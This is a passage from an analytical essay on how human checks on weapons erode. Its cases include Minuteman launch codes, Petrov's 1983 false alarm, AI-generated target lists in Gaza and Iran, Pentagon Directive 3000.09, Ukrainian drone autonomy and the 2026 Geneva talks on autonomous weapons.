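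The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether this was true. The military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 technical manual states that the dials will normally be at 00000000. The manual's firing checklist instructs a crew member to turn a switch to "enable" but has no step for entering a code. The March 1978 checklist includes that step. The Strategic Air Command's 1977 history explains that the command removed the enabling code from the launch center and arranged for higher authority to send it with the launch order.

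This evidence is strong on the main point, that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without a code from anyone outside. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if the zeros were only a resting position for the dials and the equipment stored the real code, but the crew would still have had everything it needed. The documents are less helpful on motive. Blair's claim that the command wanted to avoid delay rests on his own account, although it fits what Lemnitzer had said in 1962. Blair also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's directive, but that accusation is hard to sustain because the directive applied to weapons in NATO commands.

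The change in 1977 had more to do with money than with fear of a rogue crew. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer launch officers, each on duty more often, and it planned to let one of the two on each shift sleep. A safety rule required two people to watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years and the Air Force had ignored it. To allow this officially, the command needed a technical substitute for the second officer's watch. The cost pressure that Rasmussen blamed for drift here led the command to relax one safeguard and install another that had been missing for years.

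### Petrov's false alarm

Taking away discretion can also remove the judgment that would prevent a disaster. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed. Relations were already tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

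The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had instructions to rely on the computer, which rated the warning as highly reliable. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he doubted it because the radar operators had seen no missiles and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, adds that his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He put the odds that the warning was real at about 50-50, and was sure he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

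A strict rule would have required Petrov to pass on the computer's verdict without adding his own. The BBC account treats Soviet retaliation as almost certain in that case. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thinks this is wrong. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, sets out the procedure:

1. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
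2. If the General Staff validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders.
3. The leaders could then send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but launched nothing.
4. The General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then would the leaders decide whether to launch.

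There were no explosions that night, so this procedure should have stopped at the fourth step even if everyone had believed the computer. On his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig writes that the alarm went up the chain automatically and that at least three command centers were above Petrov's. He is certain that someone would have recognized the alarm as false. That may be too confident, since he also says that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are almost nonexistent and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. A preliminary command would also have carried risks, because it authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

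The strict reporting rule would therefore most likely have frightened the leaders for half an hour and perhaps led to one step toward readiness. A rule to launch as soon as the warning system signaled an attack would have been far more dangerous. Soviet planners considered that policy in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars would have detected incoming missiles too late. Soviet procedure and equipment already provided much of the protection against a false alarm, and Petrov's judgment added to it.

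He also had no power to launch anything, so his discretion could only slow the process down. New York's rule and Kennedy's locks both preserve that kind of discretion. Officers under Procedure 237 were always free not to shoot, and soldiers with a locked warhead can still refuse to use it after the code arrives. His case is therefore a poor argument against either measure and a better one against rules that force a person to act on a machine's assessment.

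One success is weak evidence for relying on people like Petrov. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues would have raised the alarm. Even if only half of all duty officers would have made the right call, a success like his would occur half the time. And because no American attack came, an officer who dismissed every alarm out of habit would have had a perfect record. Petrov's reasons set him apart from such an officer. The Soviet command could have written some of those reasons into a rule, such as requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor before anyone treated a handful of missiles as an attack. Such a rule would have caught the same error on any shift, but it might not have caught a different kind of false alarm.

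## Human checks on AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

Stanislav Petrov had to judge one computer warning, and he had his own reasons for doubting it. An officer who approves targets proposed by software may judge dozens in a day and know little about any of them beyond what is on the screen. Many armed forces have a written rule, often called "human in the loop", that a person must approve each attack before it happens. How carefully that person checks is usually a discretionary limit, and the rule is met whether the officer spends ten minutes on a target or ten seconds.

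Target software also reverses the order of the work. An analyst used to start from intelligence about a person or a building and make a case for attacking it, which a superior could question. Software can propose the target first, as a name with a score or a point on a map, which leaves the analyst to find a reason for rejecting it. The more targets it proposes, the less time there is to check each one. Suppose that ten analysts each work ten hours a day. Each target can have two hours of one analyst's time if the software proposes 50 a day, six minutes if it proposes 1,000, and 20 seconds if it proposes 18,000. A commander who wants the whole list cleared by evening therefore shortens the checks without anyone having to decide to be less careful.

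More time helps only if the analyst can examine evidence other than the software's output. If ten of every 100 targets are wrong, an analyst who listens to the original phone intercepts might catch eight of them. An analyst who sees only a name and a score has no basis for catching any, even with an hour per target.

### Lavender

In April 2024, six months into Israel's war with Hamas in Gaza, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a system that had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as possible targets. The account rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, to identify traits they shared. It then rated other residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched, according to a summary by Fortune (2024). A book by the commander of an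 Israeli intelligence unit describes a similar machine and lists some traits that could raise a person's score, such as changing phones every few months or moving house often, though a great many civilians in Gaza also moved often once the bombing began.

At its peak the list held up to 37,000 people, and its length depended on the score the army used as a cutoff. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to the armed groups. The army then approved the list for general use. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them did not belong to the groups. The result applied only to the cutoff in use at the time, and a lower one would have added people who matched less well. Officers said the software sometimes picked out police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, or people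 who shared a militant's name.

After the army approved the use of Lavender, officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence or to ask why the software had chosen someone. According to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, and used the time to make sure the target was male. Because the armed groups had no women in their military wings, this check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man. At 20 seconds each, ten analysts on ten-hour shifts could clear all 37,000 names in little more than two days.

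One officer said that staff at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but that "at some point we relied on the automatic system". Another recalled that superiors kept shouting for more targets.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. According to The Conversation, it called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software gathers the data and a person decides. The dispute is over how much the person did before deciding. If nobody had defined what an examination involved, the military could have required an independent one while some officers examined targets for 20 seconds.

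### What Israel changed by order

The army changed other limits openly, at least within its own ranks. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, dates the main change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, while Hamas gunmen were still inside Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier wars, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five, and only rarely ten or more.

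According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), the order also let the military attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbors, instead of only when they were alone outside. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man on Lavender's list had gone home. Abraham's sources gave similar limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter, and both investigations found that commanders had approved a few strikes on senior leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. The army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had followed the law, The Forward reported.

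| What changed | Before October 7, 2023 | Early in the war | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians at risk in one strike | Often none, sometimes five | Up to 20 | Order |
| Attacks on ordinary fighters | When alone outside | Also at home with others present | Order |
| Who could approve such strikes | More senior officers | Mid-ranking officers | Order |
| Use of Lavender's list | A supporting tool | Officers could adopt its names without seeing the evidence | Army approval after the sample |
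| Care taken over each name | Case by case | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Habit |

The army set the casualty limit on a known date and in November 2023 halved it for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, so the limit did not erode gradually. Only the checking of targets looks like the erosion of a limit that depends on individual judgment, and the evidence for that is thinner. It comes from a few unnamed officers, and no one has published a log of how long reviewers spent on each name. The army's approval also explains some of the decline in checking, because the army told officers that they did not need to look at the evidence. The rest of the decline happened within weeks, whereas maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines lengthened over three decades.

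The orders probably contributed more to civilian deaths than the hurried checks did. At an error rate of 10 percent, perfect checking would remove 100 wrong names from a list of 1,000. The orders would still allow officers to endanger up to 20 other people in each of the strikes on the remaining 900 targets.

Even the written casualty limit depended on software. Officers had to estimate how many people were inside a building to compare a strike with the limit, and the Times found that they often used what Nukta, carrying a Reuters report, calls a "crude statistical model". In Abraham's example, if the army thought that half of a neighborhood had left, the program counted five people in a house where ten normally lived. But families tend to leave or stay together, so the house more likely held ten people or nobody. Human Rights Watch (2024) questioned whether the phone-tower data behind the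 army's evacuation estimates were accurate enough for military decisions. A strike could therefore exceed the limit of 20 even when the officer's estimate was within it.

### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the campaign. The software company Palantir built Maven, which combines satellite images and other intelligence in one program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, and work that once took hours or days now takes minutes.

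Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Reports differ on what it did. The Decoder repeats earlier accounts that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Perhaps the accounts differ only on whether a point of interest counts as a target before a person accepts it. Neither says how many people reviewed the suggestions, how long they took or what share they rejected, so outsiders cannot tell from these reports whether checks in this campaign were as brief as the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

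### The Minab school

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and other estimates exceed 170. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base, but a wall went up between the two between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analyzed and Air Force Times described. By 2026 the school had its own website.

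Within days, unnamed officials told reporters that American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the girls' school. Two sources told Reuters that the military may have used outdated targeting data (The Times of Israel, *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*). *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis (Orenstein, 2026), cites a preliminary inquiry that reportedly found the site still coded as a military target. The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier (summarized in The Decoder). The analyst's note did not reach the people who planned the strike, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data.

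| Suspected cause | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile | Video that appears to show a Tomahawk, and officials' statements to reporters | Strong, though Washington had not formally accepted blame by early July |
| Outdated target data | Several reports from unnamed officials, and images of the wall | Probable |
| An analyst's lost note | One newspaper's account of the investigation | Reported, without an official finding |
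| Too many targets for the reviewers | Hundreds of sites added to the lists in the weeks before the war | Suspected; it is unclear whether the school was among them |
| A mistake by AI | Investigators examined the possibility | Unproven |

Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said a reviewer could have seen the walls and a separate entrance by comparing old satellite images with new ones, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Without it, a reviewer working from the old file would have had little reason to doubt that the school was a military building, however long the review lasted. The Minab strike is therefore weak evidence that speed wore down human judgment, and better evidence that human approval gives little protection when the approver sees the same outdated information as everyone else.

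Speed may still have contributed indirectly. According to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, staff had too many potential targets to handle, and some of the intelligence about them was years old. It is much easier to add hundreds of targets to a list in a few weeks than to add the analysts needed to update old entries.

Other safeguards had been weakened or ended by order. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration lowered the rank needed to authorize lethal force and in 2025 closed a Pentagon program, begun in 2022, that mapped where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told her that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They were not referring specifically to the Minab strike, and no published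 finding connects the closure to it.

The Pentagon could settle some of these questions. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that a missile had struck the school's site, but more than 120 days later it had still given no public account of the strike. CNN found that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

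On September 16, 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, was one of five witnesses who testified on military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes her as telling the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." In her view, the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or power to challenge the software's recommendation. She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation before it did harm. Her testimony was expert opinion rather than measurement, but the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza had described much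 the same problem from experience.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on human judgment and automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The updated version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary gives no test of what is appropriate. The directive sets no minimum time or standard of evidence for that judgment, and it does not require a person to approve each attack.

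Its main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. Each time they verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment, so they also have to decide what counts as appropriate. The armed services then train operators and write tactics for each weapon, and commanders must use it in line with that training. The officer at the screen therefore receives a written rule whose content depends largely on discretion. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, a power similar to the one NASA's managers had over the O-ring constraint.

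The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, even if software found, ranked and presented them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably covers planning software like Maven. A program could therefore propose every target in a campaign, and the missiles would remain semi-autonomous as long as a person clicked on each target.

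*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

President Trump ordered a revision of the 2023 directive on June 5, 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum gave the Pentagon until September 3 and required a review every year after that. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio's report on the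 hearing still described the 2023 directive as the standing requirement. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons went through the review (DefenseScoop, 2026), so outsiders know little about how it has applied even that version.

### The case for a fixed standard

Supporters of a fixed standard point out that federal law does not clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from choosing and killing a person without real human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this argument in a letter to the congressional committees that write the annual defense bill. The June memorandum strengthens the case for a fixed standard. Officers must follow a Pentagon directive, but the Pentagon can rewrite it, much as Philadelphia's police commissioner could abolish his department's shooting policy. Changing a law would require a vote in Congress.

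The argument against a fixed standard is that one level of judgment cannot suit every weapon. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, so the directive already exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. A minimum of five minutes per target would make the ship's defenses useless, yet it could be far too short for a strike on an apartment building. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concedes that AI processes information faster and at a larger scale than any human team can. It also warns that nobody can reliably predict how these systems behave in conditions unlike their training data, which is a reason to set different standards for missile defense at sea and an attack in a city.

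The proposals before Congress in 2026 mostly avoided that problem by leaving the level open. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defense bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate bill requires human judgment without explaining what that would look like (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to ensure that a human makes the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force (Axios, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*).

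A rule that only requires a human to decide would have changed little in Gaza, where the officers said a person authorized each bombing. Such a rule would go further than Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve weapons that attack entirely on their own, but it would not make anyone check a target list more carefully. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks for "meaningful human control", which is a stronger requirement but still needs a test for what counts as meaningful.

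Lawmakers could require specific evidence instead of a set review time. For a planned attack on a building, they could require a recent image and a second source that the software had not used. An image from any year after 2016 would have shown the wall at Minab, although someone would still have had to notice it and ask what was behind it. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and the self-defense strikes in Syria show how broadly such an exception can be applied.

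Commanders could also measure how many errors reviewers catch. If a sample shows that 10 percent of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject only three names in 1,000, the reviewers are missing at least 97 of about 100 errors. Airport security managers add images of weapons to luggage scans to see whether screeners are paying attention. An army could add targets it knows are wrong to a list, block any strike on them, and count how many the reviewers catch.

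## Ukraine: human approval of drone strikes

In early 2025 Ukrainian drone units generally kept a person in charge of each attack. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who studies military AI at CSIS, told Nover why in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Soldiers in every branch she had spoken to said they did not yet trust the technology, so a human had to be able to stop a drone before it struck. Bondar called this a "common vision" and said it was not based on any law, regulation or official strategy. In a white paper with no legal force, the Ministry of Digital Transformation said the government did not aim to limit military AI.

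Soldiers kept human approval because recognition software still made too many mistakes. It had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar said they kept the human more for safety than for ethics, which was not Ukraine's first priority while it needed weapons that could kill Russian soldiers. Many commanders were therefore keeping human approval at their own discretion, because of software errors that engineers were working to fix.

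### Why better software weakens the limit

Requiring human approval makes a unit lose some attacks, because the pilot has to stay in radio contact with the drone and the enemy can jam the radio. The unit can weigh those lost attacks against the risk, as the careful engineer did with exceptions. Suppose that letting the software choose targets would add 30 successful strikes per 100 flights, and that the unit considers one strike on its own side as bad as losing ten successful ones. By this reasoning, the unit should drop the approval requirement once the software makes fewer than three such mistakes per 100 flights. Heavier jamming acts like the engineer's deadline. If it raises the gain to 60 strikes, the unit can accept up to six mistakes, even though the software has not improved.

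People who object on principle to machines choosing whom to kill have no such break-even point. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called letting machines make that choice "a moral line that should not be crossed" in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). He would presumably still want human approval even if the software never made a mistake.

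A run of harmless exceptions may be luck, but recognition software does improve, so a unit that drops human approval because of that improvement might be right. It could still easily misjudge the risk, because it soon learns when a drone has attacked its own soldiers but may never hear that one killed a civilian or a surrendering soldier behind enemy lines. The total number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. For example, 100 attacks at a 10 percent error rate produce 10 mistakes, while 2,000 attacks at 1 percent produce 20.

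### Jamming and the last stretch

C. J. Chivers, who wrote the Times article, visited Ukrainian arms makers, test ranges and frontline units over 18 months. Most of the attack drones he describes are small quadcopters, which a pilot steers using goggles that show the drone's camera view. Both armies jam the radio link, especially around command bunkers, artillery and other valuable targets, and a drone that loses its link usually crashes. Some units responded with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt. Others let software fly the last part of the attack.

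NORDA Dynamics, a company that the physicist Nazar Bigun co-founded in 2024, makes a small module called Underdog. The pilot flies the drone toward the target, places a cursor over an object on the screen and selects "pixel lock". The software then tracks the object and steers the drone into it, even without a radio link. In a test that Chivers watched, a pilot used it to chase a moving car and took back control each time just before impact. As he turned the drone around, the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and the software also let him lock onto that. In this version, the pilot's judgment was the only check on whether the object was a proper target.

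The first modules could take over from the pilot 400 meters from the target. By the summer of 2025, they could do so from 2,000 meters. Chivers gives the top speed of such drones as about 70 miles an hour, at which they cover 400 meters in about 13 seconds and 2,000 meters in about 64. In a minute, a driver can stop to pick up a family, or a soldier can raise his hands to surrender. The pilot can still break off the attack if the link works, but the module is meant for when the link fails. A person approved the target at both distances, so both would satisfy a rule requiring human approval, although the approval could be five times as old when the drone hit from the longer distance.

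The operational pressure behind this change was severe. According to Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A drone often takes more than 20 minutes to reach its target, and enemy soldiers can escape between flights. Even at 20 minutes per flight, a lone pilot launching one drone after another would take over two hours per hit on average at a 15 percent success rate, compared with less than half an hour at 75 percent. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules.

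### Who picks the target

The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, adds target recognition. In 2025, a surveillance drone found signs of a Russian drone team at a warehouse near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones from reaching the building, so a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee. His navigator compared the camera picture with a map and agreed that they had the right building, and Lipa flipped a switch to release the drone. The drone lost contact on the way down and hit an outside wall, and nobody knows whether it hurt anyone.

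Bumblebee's software also draws green squares around possible targets, including soldiers on foot, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot still has to designate one. This helps a tired pilot, but it partly replaces searching for targets with reviewing the software's suggestions, much as Lavender did for Israeli analysts. An operator who cannot see the target can only approve the software's choice. In a report for Radio Svoboda, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote an enthusiastic description of AI that marks a target from a kilometer away, when the operator may not even see it.

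X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has gone further. Its long-range drones fly to a place such as a port and use cameras to find and hit a ship, a fuel tank or a parked aircraft. A person chooses the mission beforehand, and a fuel tank can't move or surrender. But the company's founder told Chivers that it had also developed quadcopters able to attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. A remote pilot can abort an attack the software has chosen, but if communications fail, the founder said, the drone could hunt for targets on its own. Chivers could not establish whether this had happened in combat. The company was also experimenting with facial recognition so that a drone could find and kill a particular person.

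| System | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary piloted drone | Little beyond keeping the drone steady | Everything until impact, if the link holds |
| Underdog module | Steers the last stretch, up to 2,000 meters | Which object to attack |
| Bumblebee | Highlights possible targets and steers the attack | Which of them to attack |
| X-Drone long-range drones | Find and hit an object such as a fuel tank | The mission and the kind of target |
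| X-Drone quadcopters | Can pick out and attack soldiers | Whether to abort, if the link holds |

US Directive 3000.09 would class the Underdog and the Bumblebee as semi-autonomous, and the X-Drone quadcopter as autonomous whenever it chose its own target. Moving from semi-autonomous to autonomous takes less engineering than it appears to, because a drone that can recognize a soldier and steer into a target the pilot marks needs little more than permission to do both in sequence.

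Many of the people who build and fly these weapons have their own limits. A Bumblebee test pilot told Chivers "that we need to leave the final judgment to the human being". Schmidt has said that a weapon that made the decision on its own "would be terrible", though he has pointed out that Russia and China have no such doctrine. Bigun visits friends' graves in a military cemetery in Lviv and says they motivate him to continue. He said of the technology, "I think we created the monster". An officer who introduces new equipment in the Khartia Brigade, where Lipa serves, was more worried about quality; he and other technicians found the AI-enhanced weapons brittle and less accurate than a skilled pilot.

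These convictions do not bind anyone else. Chivers notes that many Ukrainian systems with a human override are cheap, and that a good programmer could copy and modify them. At the end of 2025, pilots still flew most drones by hand, and these hand-flown drones caused most battlefield wounds.

### The 2024 test

At least one team may have removed human approval of strikes before any of these systems became common. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* disclosed the test on June 10, 2026. The magazine had interviewed Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

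Kokhanovskyy said that around mid-2024 a team sent ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Their software searched the area and attacked what it found. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

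The account rests on the word of a drone supplier, who has an interest in drones' reputation for deadliness. As of August, UNITED24 Media knew of no other evidence that drones had killed soldiers without a human choosing the target, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted that Kyiv had not confirmed the test. The modest result of two soldiers and a truck from ten drones makes the story somewhat more believable, since someone inventing a success would probably have claimed more.

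If he is right, the team used the drones before the software was reliable, sending them to a place where the commander presumably expected to find only Russians, so that telling friend from enemy mattered less. People still chose the area and time of the attack, but that is closer to laying a minefield than to choosing a target. The danger to Ukrainian troops, which had been most units' reason for requiring human approval, was then small. But no one would have noticed a Russian who was wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law of war protects. Gerald Mako points out in the Small Wars Journal article that drones without a link also leave investigators little to examine, because there may be no video and no operator's log.

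### Is there a written ban?

Reports from 2026 give conflicting accounts of Ukraine's rules, sometimes within a single article. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but he cites no document. UNITED24 Media states that current Defense Ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target, but later in the same article it says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons.

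The ministry's position is probably that software may guide a drone but a person must confirm the target. Some writers seem to have shortened that to a ban on AI in the final stage, but a literal ban is hard to believe. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense AI Center that the ministry set up in March 2026, has openly described computer vision that steers a drone onto its target in the last seconds. In the same interview, summarized in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, he said that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human still made the final decision.

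The closest thing to a published rule is *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet of guidelines from the humanitarian organization Geneva Call. Two of its four authors are lawyers at the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch. The booklet calls for "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack, and for crews to keep detailed records of each mission. But it only recommends that soldiers study and apply it, and acknowledges a "lack of clear regulations" for the Ukrainian armed forces. Its checklist forbids a launch until the crew has confirmed every point, unless a superior commander authorizes the launch anyway.

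| Document or statement | Date | On human approval | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital ministry's white paper | By early 2025 | Does not aim to limit military AI | None in law |
| Guidelines co-written by military lawyers | By January 2026 | The operator keeps the final decision | Recommended |
| Tsvok's interview | July 2026 | A human keeps the final call | Official statement |
| Defense Ministry rules | Reported in August 2026 | A human must verify the target | Wording and date unknown |

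In 2026, the armed forces also approved a concept for using AI. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* reports that the military created special units to test the technology in combat, but does not mention any rule about human approval. Until the ministry publishes its rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a pilot who let a drone strike targets without human approval would be breaking an order or only a custom, or whether anyone would punish him.

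The booklet recommends that an autonomous drone switch to a safe mode when it loses its link, for example by flying home or shutting down. This would matter a great deal if the military enforced it. The booklet uses "autonomous" for drones that find and select their own targets, so an Underdog drone that a pilot has already locked onto a truck would probably be exempt. An X-Drone quadcopter that started to hunt alone when communications failed would be doing the opposite of what the lawyers advise. A safe mode built into the drone would be a technical lock, but it would also give Russian jammers a way to turn back every autonomous drone, so a unit at the front would be tempted to remove it.

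Officials have mostly favored more autonomy in their public statements. When Ukraine's Ministry of Defence offered its partners real battlefield data for training AI models, defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems". He spoke of drones that would detect targets faster and help inform decisions, which is compatible with human approval. In April, Tsvok told the Associated Press, in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, that the aim was battlefield efficiency and not "100% autonomy". If efficiency is the standard, human approval would be dropped once it became inefficient.

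### The Geneva conference

An international treaty would be a written rule that no Ukrainian commander could lift. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

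The draft lost much of its content before the convention's review conference met in November. American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards, according to a Washington Post report that NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that one of these safeguards required a human to check the target before a strike.

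At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power, proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. After an all-night session that ended on November 21, delegates agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian. The talks will continue until 2028.

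Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, whereas JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. Brazil's ambassador said in the same report that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

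The consensus rule lets the states that most want these weapons veto limits on them, much as NASA's managers could waive the O-ring constraint. Ukraine has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role in using force, according to Mako. But Kyiv has little reason to hurry toward a treaty during the war, because if Russia refused to join, the treaty would bind Ukraine but not Russia.

### Erosion or a justified extension?

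Each step toward automating drone strikes in Ukraine has a reasonable explanation. Jamming made drones crash, so engineers automated the last part of the flight. They tested the software on parked objects before moving ones, and pilots reported what failed. Units used the software for more tasks once it had performed well, and the higher success rates are evidence that this worked. A pilot chose each target for the Underdog and the Bumblebee, so it would be odd to say that the limit on who decides to kill had eroded.

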